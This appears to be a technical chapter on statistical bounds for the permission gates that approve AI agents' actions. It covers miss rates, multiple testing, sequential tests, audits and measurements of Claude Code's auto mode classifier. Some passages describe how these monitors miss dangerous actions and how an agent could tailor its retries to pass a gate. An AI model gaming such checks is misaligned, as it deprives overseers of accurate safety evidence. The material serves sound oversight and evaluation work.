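Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence*, show how to check overlap in a comparison of two antidepressants. They used 59,038 background variables to estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving one drug instead of the other. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially. After grouping patients with similar scores, the researchers checked that every variable's average differed between the drugs by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

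An operator can do the same with past actions by estimating, from traffic and write volume, how likely each table was to get an index. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, the gate should treat the effect as unknown and request an experiment.

### Testing the bound on actions with no effect

A4 can fail because of small samples, as with the Wald bound, or because of any of the biases above. An operator can test for all of these problems together by running the estimator on cases where the true effect is known to be zero. For example, an index cannot affect response times in the week before anyone added it. If the gate analyses 100 such cases with a 95 percent bound, about 5 of the bounds should be above 0. Ten or more would suggest that A4 fails, since a valid bound would produce that many less than 3 percent of the time if the cases are independent.

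Epidemiologists call these cases negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues used outcomes that neither antidepressant was thought to affect, along with synthetic outcomes with a known effect, and found that their 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time. They then used the errors on these controls to recalibrate the intervals, which brought coverage close to 95 percent.

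A gate can use a simple version of this correction. Let m be the average estimate on the negative controls, and let s be the standard deviation of the bias from case to case. The recalibrated lower bound is

θ̂ − m − 1.645 × √(SE² + s²).

When m and s are both 0.10 milliseconds and the standard error is 0.15, recalibration lowers the bound for an estimated saving of 0.50 from +0.25 to +0.10. The marginal index with an estimated saving of 0.27 now fails, with a bound of −0.13.

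Recalibration works only if the bias in the controls resembles the bias in the case at hand. In the simulations in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2021), recalibration raised coverage in most scenarios, especially those with unmeasured confounding, but did not consistently correct the estimate.

Schuemie and colleagues report one case in which recalibration clearly failed. Five randomized trials had found fewer sexual side effects with the antidepressant bupropion than with comparable drugs. In one database, however, the recalibrated estimate was a 43 percent higher rate of decreased libido with bupropion than with sertraline, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 89 percent higher. The researchers suspect that the patients who received bupropion already differed in ways the data did not record. Because the whole interval lies above zero,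 a gate using it would have treated an effect in the wrong direction as established.

### Records from supervised work

Many gates learn from actions that a person has already reviewed, and the review changes the data. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful, and a reviewer stops 90 of the harmful ones and approves everything else. The log of executed actions then has 910 entries, 10 of them harmful, and the exact 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.9 percent. If the operator removes the reviewer because of that figure, the failure rate will be 10 percent.

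Taneja and Weber's rule lets an agent act unattended after enough clean approvals in a row. They acknowledge that the approvals measure the failure rate with a reviewer present, while the operator needs the rate without one. They know of no way to work out the second rate from the approval record alone.

Their rule is less exposed than the log in the example, because a rejection resets the count to zero instead of disappearing from the data. But a harmful action that the reviewer approves by mistake counts as clean unless someone notices the damage. If the reviewer catches only half of the harmful proposals, an agent that proposes harmful actions 10 percent of the time has only 5 percent of its proposals rejected. It is then as likely to reach 59 clean approvals in a row as an agent with a 5 percent failure rate and a perfect reviewer.

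Taneja and Weber also warn that an agent's repeated actions on one resource are correlated, so the required number of clean runs is a minimum. In an extreme case, runs might come in batches of ten that always succeed or fail together. Sixty clean runs would then count as only six independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 39 percent instead of just under 5.

The operator can get better evidence by having a second person grade a random sample of the agent's original proposals, including those the first reviewer rejected. Random selection is important. Brom audits a random 5 percent of the answers that a gate accepts, because the answers the gate passes to a person are the uncertain ones and do not represent the rest.

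### Changes in language, input and time

A bound applies to the conditions under which the operator collected the data. Brom tested how far a guarantee carries over with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. Brom set a confidence threshold on English requests so that at least 95 percent of accepted answers would be correct, then applied it to separate requests in 51 other locales (versions for particular languages and regions). Brom repeated the calibration with 2,000 random samples and counted the guarantee as holding in a locale if it failed in at most 5 percent of the samples. The guarantee held in 8 of the 51 locales.

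Accuracy among the accepted English answers was 96.2 percent, only 1.2 points above the target, so a small drop in another locale was enough to break the guarantee. The guarantee held in every locale where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and failed in all the others. Jev's probabilities were little help in detecting these failures, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy was at most 3 percentage points in every locale.

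Smaller changes can have the same effect. A mix of typing errors, missing punctuation and similar noise lowered Jev's accuracy in English from 96.1 to 94.8 percent. The threshold Brom had set on clean text then missed the 95 percent target in 75 percent of the calibrations. *What Can Be Enforced?* also shows that calibration on benign data does not carry over to manipulated inputs.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate on data from the new conditions, but this can greatly reduce the number of cases that the gate decides alone. Brom recalibrated Laya, an openly available model, separately in each locale. With the Learn then Test procedure, Laya met the promised 95 percent level in 35 of the 51 locales, but it decided a median of 45 requests per 1,000 alone. When thresholds were chosen by measured accuracy, without a bound, it decided 257 per 1,000 alone but met the promised level in 3 locales.

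Recalibration also lags behind changes over time. In one of Brom's tests, requests on new topics began to arrive partway through. A model with a fixed threshold fell below its 95 percent target in 94 percent of the later blocks of 500 requests. Resetting the threshold after every block reduced this to 37 percent but required human labels for about 30 percent of all requests.

### Allowing for the bias that remains

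When an experiment is impossible, the operator can still calculate how much bias would change a verdict. For a single estimate, this is the distance from the lower bound to the threshold. In Rovai's add_index example, the verdict is EXECUTE and the bound is 2.85 milliseconds above 0, so confounding would have to account for at least 92 percent of the measured saving before the gate refused. The marginal index, with an estimated saving of 0.27 milliseconds, also gets an EXECUTE verdict, but a bias of just over 0.02 milliseconds would be enough to change it.

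*Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026) extends this kind of sensitivity analysis to the common case where a small experiment gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate and large logs give a precise but possibly biased one. The b-value is the amount of bias, measured in standard errors of the unbiased estimate, at which the combined evidence stops being significant.

Suppose an experiment measures a saving of 0.50 milliseconds with a standard error of 0.40, and the logs show 0.45 with a standard error of 0.10. The experiment's one-sided lower bound is −0.16, so the gate would refuse. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined saving of 0.45 and a lower bound of +0.29. The logs have 94 percent of the weight, so the combined bound stays at or above 0 if they overstate the saving by at most about 0.31 milliseconds. Dividing this limit by the experiment's standard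 error of 0.40 gives a one-sided b-value of about 0.78.

The operator must then judge whether a bias of 0.31 milliseconds is plausible. Comparing the two estimates hardly helps, because the experiment is so imprecise that a one-sided 5 percent test of their difference would detect a bias of that size only about 19 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues recommend a different way of combining the estimates, called soft thresholding, which limits the influence of the logs when they disagree strongly with the experiment.

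The operator can also build an allowance for bias into the rule. If the bias is at most B, the gate can use

LCB = θ̂ − B − 1.645 × SE,

and its miss rate will be at most 5 percent. This is the one-sided form of a bias-aware interval. The guarantee is only as good as B, however. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026), which builds such intervals for data with poor overlap, warns that they do not protect against biases outside the assumed limits, and that estimating those limits from the same outcomes breaks the guarantee. One reasonable source for B is a set of earlier actions for which the operator has both a log estimate and a later experiment.

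Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, calculates how much harder the allowance makes it for an improvement to pass. If B is 0.3 milliseconds and the logs are unbiased, an index that saves less than 0.3 milliseconds will almost never pass once the sample is large. If the logs understate the saving by the full 0.3, the index has to save more than 0.6 before its chance of passing exceeds 5 percent. Freeman calls this range of up to twice B the dead zone and recommends reporting it alongside the interval. More data does not shrink it, so the operator can permit these smaller improvements only by finding evidence that justifies a smaller B.

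## Adjusting for many actions, many tests and repeated tries

The bounds so far limit the error in one test of one action. A gate in use runs thousands of tests, and it may test the same action several times. The operator may have to divide α among the tests, depending on how the gate combines their results and what the operator has promised.

### All must pass, or any may pass

Suppose a gate calculates K lower bounds on the effect of one action. An all-must-pass rule permits the action only if every bound is at least 0. An any-may-pass rule permits it if one or more bounds are at least 0.

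The all-must-pass rule needs no division. If the action is harmful and bound j is valid, then

P(all K bounds ≥ 0) ≤ P(bound j ≥ 0) ≤ α.

The other K − 1 bounds can be badly biased without raising the limit, because they can only add refusals.

Under an any-may-pass rule with K bounds, the chance of a false execution can be as high as Kα, even if each bound is valid at level α. For five bounds at the 5 percent level, the chance is 25 percent if the errors never coincide, 23 percent if they are independent, and 5 percent if they always coincide. Testing each bound at α/K (the Bonferroni correction) brings the limit back down to α.

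Tang and colleagues' memory gate uses an all-must-pass rule, admitting a lesson only if it passes all three checks. A bad lesson gets through only if it passes a check it should have failed, so for a single lesson each check can use the full α. However, the rule rejects more good lessons than a single check would. If a good lesson passes each check 80 percent of the time, independently, it passes all three only 51 percent of the time.

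### CIVeX's candidate graphs

When the operator supplies K candidate graphs, CIVeX also requires all of them to pass, since the lowest bound has to clear the threshold. In the main text, Rovai concludes that α needs no correction as long as one of the graphs is correct. But the proof in the appendix tests each graph's bound at α/K and adds up the errors.

The argument above shows that the main text is right. The appendix version is safe too, but stricter than necessary. It tests the correct graph's bound at α/K, so it limits the miss rate to α/K instead of α. With five graphs, the limit falls from 5 to 1 percent and the multiple rises from 1.645 to 2.326. Even if all five graphs gave the same estimate, an action that passed 80 percent of the time without the correction would pass only 56 percent of the time with it. Rovai ran every experiment with a single graph, where the two versions are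 identical, so the discrepancy does not affect the published results.

Rovai adds that the gate would need α/K if it accepted an action whenever any graph's bound cleared 0. But this correction would not be enough, because it works only if every bound is valid, and a graph that omits a confounder may give an invalid one. If the omission biases the estimate upwards by four standard errors, an action that is only just harmful passes 99 percent of the time at the 5 percent level and 95 percent at the 1 percent level.

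### Errors that accumulate over many actions

An operator who promises only a miss rate does not need to divide α, because the limit on that rate is the same however many actions the gate tests. A promise that nothing will go wrong all month is much harder to keep.

Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 percent will fail about 5 times in 1,000 unattended actions and has a 99.3 percent chance of failing at least once. The failure rate would have to be about 0.005 percent to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 58,400 runs without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula.

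Permissions accumulate errors in the same way. Taneja and Weber's gate keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and class of action. If an operator decides whether to grant 100 permissions, and the agent deserves none of them, a 5 percent chance of wrongly granting each one leads to about 5 wrong grants on average and a 99.4 percent chance of at least one. This is the worst case. If the agent deserves 90 of the permissions, the operator should expect at most 0.5 wrong grants, and the chance of at least one is at most 40 percent.

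To limit that chance to 5 percent for the whole set, the operator can allow each permission an error of 0.05 percent. At a tolerance of 5 percent, this raises the number of clean runs needed for each permission from 59 to 149. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes only about two and a half times as much data, because the required number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/α. For a normally distributed estimate, the multiple of the standard error doubles from 1.645 to 3.29.

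A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of permitted actions that are harmful, as the actions arrive. One simple method, LOND, tests action number t at the level

α × γₜ × (number of actions permitted so far + 1),

where the weights γₜ add up to 1. Each permitted action makes later tests easier, so a gate that sees mostly good proposals remains usable for longer.

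*PACE* (2026), a gate for agents that modify themselves, tests each proposed change at level α with no correction across changes. In its experiments, a variant that controlled the false discovery rate was so conservative that it sometimes missed the genuine improvement. But without a correction, the expected number of bad changes accepted can keep growing as more changes are proposed.

### Episodes of many steps

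Errors also accumulate within a single task. *What Can Be Enforced?* considers an episode, one run of an agent with up to H proposed actions, and counts it as unsafe if the gate lets through at least one harmful action. If an agent proposes 20 harmful actions and the gate has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one, the episode has a 64 percent chance of being unsafe.

Theorem 4 of the paper shows that this probability is at most δ if the gate's threshold keeps the miss rate at each step to at most δ/H. The miss rates over H steps then add up to at most δ, so the limit holds whether or not the misses are independent. For 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the miss rate at each step must be at most 0.25 percent.

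Such a low rate requires many labelled examples of harmful actions. The paper uses conformal risk control, which in effect adds one miss to those it observes, so with n harmful examples it cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Certifying a rate of 5 percent takes at least 19 examples, and 0.25 percent takes at least 399. If there are fewer examples than the target rate requires, the gate has to block every action.

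This happened in the paper's own test, even for single actions. Each calibration used about half of the 35 harmful instructions, which is fewer than the 19 needed at δ = 0.05. The thresholds for all 23 judges therefore blocked everything, and even a perfect judge would have had the same result.

Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division by H. The operator treats each recorded episode as one example, which counts as a failure if the gate would have let through any harmful action in it. Only the harmful action with the lowest risk score in each episode matters, because a threshold that catches it also catches the others. The operator chooses a threshold that keeps the failure rate over episodes within δ. In principle, 19 episodes are enough for a 5 percent limit, whatever their length.

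The δ/H rule divides the allowed rate of unsafe episodes, δ, by the number of steps, H. How much stricter this is than necessary depends on whether misses cluster within episodes. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 0.25 percent over 20 harmful steps makes 4.9 percent of episodes unsafe, so the rule is barely stricter than a 5 percent limit requires. But an agent may propose the same harmful action at every step, and the gate may miss either all of them or none. A miss rate of 5 percent per step would then keep unsafe episodes to 5 percent, and δ/H would be 20 times too strict.

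The calibration episodes have to represent later ones, including their length and mix of tasks. The limit also applies to all episodes together, so if only one episode in ten contains a harmful proposal, a 5 percent limit allows the gate to fail in half of those. An operator can prevent this by calibrating only on episodes that contain a harmful proposal.

### Choosing a threshold from the calibration data

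An operator who tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps the most convenient is also running many tests. Both rules that Brom tested choose thresholds this way. Each of the 190 evaluations used thousands of calibration samples, and Brom counted a rule as failing if clearly more than 5 percent of the samples led to a threshold whose true accuracy was too low. The rule based on measured accuracy failed in 147 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed in none. On average, the measured-accuracy rule chose a threshold with too low a true accuracy in 29 to 48 percent of samples, depending on the type of model, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 percent for Learn then Test.

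For each threshold, Learn then Test calculates a p-value, here the probability of seeing so few wrong answers if the true accuracy were exactly the target. The following invented sample shows how it works with a target of 95 percent:

| Confidence threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Measured accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 98.7% | 1.8% |
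| 0.90 | 200 | 6 | 97.0% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 8 | 97.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.70 | 500 | 25 | 95.0% | 55% |

Learn then Test checks thresholds from the highest down and stops when a p-value exceeds 5 percent. It skips any threshold that accepts too few answers to pass even with no errors. Here 0.99 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so it returns 0.95. The measured-accuracy rule would choose 0.70.

Learn then Test can use the full 5 percent for every test because it returns a threshold only if that threshold and all earlier ones in the sequence pass. For it to return any threshold whose true accuracy is below the target, the first such threshold must pass its test, which happens with probability at most 5 percent. This limit holds however many thresholds follow.

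The proof assumes that the operator fixes the thresholds and their order before seeing the data. As is common, Brom used the confidence values in the sample as thresholds, so the guarantee was only approximate.

A rule that returns the lowest threshold to pass anywhere, 0.85 in this example, is an any-may-pass rule. Brom tested a Bayesian version and found that it clearly failed to meet its guarantee in only one of the 190 evaluations, with a failure rate of 5.5 percent. Another six were too close to call. The error probably stayed low because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so their tests tend to be wrong together. The rule also let the models decide an average of 16 to 73 more requests per 1,000 than Learn then Test did, depending on the type of model.

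Another method, selection with guaranteed risk, searches the thresholds by repeated halving and divides α by the number of halvings. For 1,000 thresholds, it runs 10 tests at 0.5 percent each. When Brom required 99 percent accuracy from the model Jev on Portuguese requests, Jev could decide 156 of every 1,000 requests on its own under this method, compared with 338 under Learn then Test.

None of these methods protects against a change in the data. Brom also checked the thresholds on requests from the same dataset that were not in the original sample. The Learn then Test guarantee failed in two of six cases, and in one of them it failed for 30 percent of the calibration samples.

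### Looking again as data arrives

A gate may also recalculate its bound as results come in and permit the action as soon as the bound passes. This raises the error, as the fixed tests for a 5 percent tolerance described earlier can show. Each test has an error of about 5 percent if the operator chooses it in advance. An operator might instead start with the test that requires 59 runs with no failures. Whenever the agent fails a test, the operator moves on to the next one, which is longer but allows one more failure. The overall error is then higher than for a single test because the agent has more than one chance to pass.

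| Runs completed | Chance that an agent failing 5% of the time has passed |
|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 10.6% |

If the operator keeps testing, the chance approaches 100 percent, because the running estimate for an agent exactly at the tolerance will eventually differ from the tolerance by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

A confidence sequence fixes this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 1 − α. The operator can then stop at any time, for any reason. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses one to decide when an agent has played enough hands of a game to estimate its average payoff to a chosen precision.

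*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides α over all possible sample sizes. The check after n measurements gets an error allowance of

αₙ = 6α / (π²n²).

These allowances add up to α, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. For scores between 0 and 1, a one-sided Hoeffding bound has a margin of √( ln(1/αₙ) / (2n) ). The paper's two-sided version has ln(2/αₙ) in place of ln(1/αₙ).

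An operator who checks less often can use a smaller margin by applying the same formula to the number of the check instead of the number of measurements. The table compares the margins at α = 0.05, with the middle column assuming checks after 100, 200, 400 measurements and so on:

| Measurements | One planned check | A check at each doubling | A check after every measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.252 |
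| 400 | 0.061 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
| 1,600 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Suppose the average score is 0.86 after 1,600 measurements and the gate requires a lower bound of at least 0.80. The bound is 0.829 with one planned check and 0.814 with a check each time the number of measurements doubles, so the gate permits the action in both cases. With a check after every measurement, the bound is 0.784, so the gate has to wait.

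An operator who wants complete freedom over when to stop testing needs intervals that are valid at all sample sizes at once. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a series of intervals is valid for every stopping rule only if it meets this condition. The condition is necessary because one possible rule is to stop the first time the interval is wrong.

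For pass/fail records, an e-process is usually much tighter than the Hoeffding margins above. It measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. To test whether an agent's failure rate is below 5 percent, the gate can start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.04 after each clean run and by 0.24 after each failure, and grant permission when the stake reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, the stake does not grow on average, because

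0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1.

With a higher failure rate, it shrinks on average. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality.

| Failures | Runs needed in a single planned test | Runs needed with a check after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 77 |
| 1 | 93 | 114 |
| 2 | 124 | 152 |
| 3 | 153 | 189 |

The operator can move down the last column freely, and the total error stays within 5 percent. This costs about a quarter more runs than a planned test. (Betting the whole stake each time would multiply it by 1/0.95 after a clean run and by 0 after a failure. The gate would then need 59 clean runs, exactly as in the zero-failure test, and one failure would rule the agent out for good.)

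*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when a language model has given one answer often enough to stop sampling. *PACE* uses an e-process to compare an agent with a modified version. In its experiments, a test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as the e-process when the improvement was obvious. For smaller improvements, the fixed-size test missed the gain when it used too few tasks and wasted evaluations when it used too many.

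### Retries on fresh data

If a gate tests each retry on new data at the full 5 percent level, a harmful action just below the threshold has more than a 50 percent chance of passing within 14 tries. Taneja and Weber's reset rule allows unlimited retries. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time has a 4.8 percent chance of getting 59 clean approvals in a row on its first attempt, but a 94 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 reviews. The rule is better at stopping worse agents, since one that fails 10 percent of the time needs about 5,000 reviews on average to get 59 in a row.

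An operator can keep the reset but raise the requirement with each new attempt. If attempt j has an error allowance of α/(j(j + 1)), which gives α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, the total never exceeds α. The agent then needs 72 clean approvals at the first attempt, 94 after one rejection, 107 after two and 151 after nine.

The betting rule achieves the same limit without discarding earlier evidence. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time would need about 120 reviews on average, compared with 81 under the reset rule. In exchange, an agent that fails 5 percent of the time would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever getting permission.

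### Retries on the same data

Resubmitting an identical action with identical data does no harm, because the gate calculates the same bound again. The risk comes from changing the proposal and testing it on the same data. Sun and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on one benchmark:

- The gate picks the best of several candidates. With eight useless candidates and independent tests at 5 percent, the chance that at least one passes is 34 percent.
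- The gate repeats this over many rounds.
- The agent designs later candidates in response to earlier results.

Dividing α by the number of tests corrects for many actions and many tests, but not for repeated tries. An agent that sees which cases it failed can write a change that fixes only those cases. The change then depends on the test data, which violates an assumption of the test.

Sun and colleagues therefore tell the agent only which candidate, if any, the gate promoted. The test data can then influence later candidates only through these decisions, and the gate can divide α over every possible history of decisions. With K candidates per round and p promotions so far, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories before round t. The allowance for each candidate in that round is

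α / ( t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ).

If the gate has refused everything so far, p is 0 and only one history is possible. An agent can therefore retry on the same data until its first success, with allowances of α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, provided it tests one proposal at a time and learns only that the gate refused it. This stops working if the refusal message includes the lower bound, because the agent can use it to choose a next proposal that is more likely to pass. The gate can record the bound in the auditor's log instead.

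Sun and colleagues compared several rules in 30 runs of 200 rounds each, with up to eight candidates per round. In each run, an agent modified a program that classifies land by its type of forest cover. These are the results with 2,000 test cases:

| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | Final gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the candidate with the best measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
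| Test each candidate at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide 5% equally among 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Divide 5% over decision histories | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The uncorrected 5 percent test did better than the theory guarantees, probably because most bad candidates were clearly worse than the current version. Equal division avoided false promotions but also blocked most of the real improvements. Dividing over histories gives a candidate in the first round an error allowance of 0.16 percent, 50 times as much as under equal division, which may explain how the gate could promote large early improvements. Part of that allowance is used for a lower bound on the size of the gain.

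### CIVeX's EXPERIMENT verdict

An EXPERIMENT verdict adds no extra test on its first use, even though the agent gathers new data and submits the action again. CIVeX returns EXPERIMENT when the graph shows that the logs cannot identify the effect, before it compares any bound with the threshold. The first submission therefore cannot cause a false execution. The only test is on the new, randomized data, and it can use the full α.

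An action gets another chance to pass if the bound from its first experiment falls short and the agent gathers more data in a second. It also gets one if an agent resubmits it with more logs after a REJECT, or if a gate requests more data whenever 0 lies between its lower and upper bounds. Rovai's simulations allowed only one experiment per action, so they do not measure the effect of repeated experiments. An operator who allows more than one can divide α among the attempts or calculate a confidence sequence from all the experimental data together.

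## Measuring the false execution rate of a gate in use

Dividing α correctly does not help if a graph omits a hidden cause or the logs come from the wrong conditions. An operator can check for such failures by testing the gate on actions already known to be harmful and counting how many it permits. This audit also works for gates that use no confidence bound, such as a yes-or-no classifier. The result is only an estimate, so the operator needs a confidence bound on it too.

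### Running an audit

Suppose the operator collects n harmful actions and the gate permits x of them. The estimated miss rate is x/n. The concern is that the true rate is higher, so the figure to report is a one-sided upper bound, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson formula. If the gate permits none of the actions, the 95 percent bound depends only on n:

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Harmful cases needed, with no misses | Real proposals to label if one in 1,000 is harmful |
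|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |

A gate with a true miss rate of 0.2 percent has only a 55 percent chance of passing a 299-case audit that allows no misses. An audit that allows one miss needs 473 cases for the same 1 percent bound, but the same gate would pass it 76 percent of the time. As with any fixed test, the operator has to choose the number of allowed misses before the audit starts.

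The last column shows why a random sample of real traffic is rarely practical. Operators instead collect examples of harmful actions from incident records, write them by hand or simulate them. Each action's label has to come from a source other than the gate. For a gate like CIVeX, whose decisions depend on the size of an effect, a log almost never contains the true effect size, so the audit needs a randomized experiment or a simulation.

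The audit should also test the whole gate. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier does not check edits to files inside the project folder. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions it evaluated. The whole gate missed 81.0 percent, because some of the dangerous actions were file edits that skipped the classifier.

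### CIVeX's benchmark

Rovai built Causal-ToolBench from six kinds of task: database indexes, service restarts, migrations, caches, log retention and git branches. Within each kind, roughly half the actions are safe and the rest are harmful, so a gate cannot do well by judging an action from its name. For each case, the simulator sets the true effect and generates a confounded log. It also generates data with random assignment, which the gate receives if it asks for an experiment and the case allows one.

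The confounding is moderate in 1,050 cases and adversarial in the other 840, where a strong hidden variable makes harmful actions look beneficial and beneficial ones look harmful.

The scoring rule rewards a gate for permitting safe actions and refusing harmful ones. The penalty for refusing a safe action is 30 percent of the benefit the action would have brought. The shares below are calculated from the published results.

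| Gate | Confounding | Harmful actions permitted | Safe actions permitted | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVeX | Moderate | 0% | 60% | 2.29 |
| PolicyGate | Moderate | 0% | 100% | 2.90 |
| Refuse everything | Moderate | 0% | 0% | 1.43 |
| Perfect knowledge | Moderate | 0% | 100% | 2.90 |
| CIVeX | Adversarial | 0% | 72% | 2.23 |
| PolicyGate | Adversarial | 62% | 13% | −0.27 |
| Refuse everything | Adversarial | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |
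| Perfect knowledge | Adversarial | 0% | 100% | 2.76 |

Under adversarial confounding, CIVeX's utility of 2.23 is about 81 percent of the ideal 2.76. That percentage slightly overstates its performance, since a gate that refuses everything scores 0.99. CIVeX achieved about 70 percent of the possible improvement over refusing everything.

CIVeX had no false executions in 1,890 cases, and Rovai uses the rule of three to put the upper bound at 0.16 percent. This bounds the joint rate, because it divides by all the cases. A false execution can occur only on a harmful action, and about 910 of the cases were harmful, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.33 percent, roughly twice the published figure. CIVeX permitted about 640 actions, so the upper bound on the per-execution rate is about 0.47 percent.

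These figures are still low and well within the 5 percent that CIVeX's confidence bound allows. They apply to this benchmark, which has perfect experiments and correct graphs.

### Cases that fail together

All three bounds assume that cases are independent trials. But audit cases can be clustered, meaning correlated with one another, just as an agent's repeated actions on one resource can be.

Rovai's cases come from seven random seeds (starting numbers for the simulator), with 270 cases from each. He recommends treating the seeds as clusters when generalizing. With seven clusters, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/7, or 42.9 percent, but the rule is inaccurate for such a small number. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35 percent. This bound applies to the share of seeds in which CIVeX would make at least one false execution, so it is very conservative as a bound on the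 miss rate.

Seeds are probably the wrong clusters. Rovai assumes that the simulator draws every case independently. If so, two cases from the same seed have no more in common than two from different seeds, and 0.33 percent is the right bound for new cases from the same simulator. For an operator who wants to use CIVeX on other kinds of task, the relevant clusters are the kinds of task. The benchmark has six kinds, and no failures in six gives an upper bound of 39 percent. Running more seeds would not lower that bound, since every seed uses the same six kinds.

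CIVeX permitted 10 of the 487 harmful cases in the IHDP data, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3.5 percent if the cases are independent. However, the harmful cases come from ten sets of 747 cases, and each set has its own simulated outcomes. The 95 percent interval for CIVeX's average utility runs from 4.02 to 10.63, which is very wide for 7,470 cases and suggests that the sets differ a lot. Rovai does not report whether the 10 misses were spread across the sets or came mostly from one, so the published figures are not enough to calculate a bound by set.

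A standard approximation shows how much clustering matters. If each cluster contains m cases, and the results of two cases in the same cluster have correlation ρ, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 cases in clusters of 10, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 526 cases, and a correlation of 1 leaves 100.

The choice of cluster can change a study's conclusion. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested a gate that accepts an update to a machine-learning model only if the lower end of the update's estimated gain exceeds a margin. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20 percent of the updates that a simpler rule accepted brought no improvement on new data, compared with none of those the gate accepted. The 95 percent interval for this reduction excluded zero when Sunaryono treated the tasks as independent. But eight of the tasks came from two health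 surveys, four from each, and the interval included zero when Sunaryono grouped the tasks by their six sources.

Running the same case several times does not add independent cases, but it can show whether the verdict is stable, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same input. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) measures this with a flip rate, the share of repeated reviews in which the verdict changes. Cursor, a coding tool with its own classifier gate, used repeated runs to find unstable cases and then tightened the classifier until it was more consistent.

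### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic published its first measurements of auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode's classifier first ran a fast filter that erred towards blocking, then used a slower model call to recheck only what the filter had flagged.

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangerous actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
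| Real calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

Anthropic gives only percentages, but 9 is the only number of misses out of 52 that rounds to 17 percent. If there were 9 misses, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is about 28 percent, and the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is about 30 percent. That count may be wrong, because the filter's 6.6 percent does not match any whole number of misses out of 52 (3 would be 5.8 percent and 4 would be 7.7 percent). Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

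The 52 cases are also far from a random sample. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the filter and to decide how much of the session to give the classifier. A classifier tuned on its own test cases usually does somewhat better on them than on new ones.

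The synthetic set gives a much tighter upper bound of about 7.1 percent because it has nearly 20 times as many cases. That bound covers only attempts to leak data, not deleted branches or excessive permissions.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger test with 1,053 paid testers working in a study environment. In each session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode missed 116, or 11 percent, and the upper bound on its miss rate is about 12.7 percent if the cases are independent.

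Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers also missed 110 of them. Adding a typical tester as a second check would therefore have caught only six more.

Anthropic does not state how many different commands the vendor used. The 1,053 testers are separate people, so the sample is large for measuring human attention, but it may be much smaller for measuring a classifier. If there were only 20 commands, and the classifier always gave the same verdict on each, the evidence would be closer to 2 misses in 20. The upper bound would then be 28 percent, no better than in March.

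The same article has an example in which the clusters are known. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested 72 scenarios of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. It ran each scenario 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The upper bound on the success rate depends on how strongly the ten attempts in a scenario are correlated:

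| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
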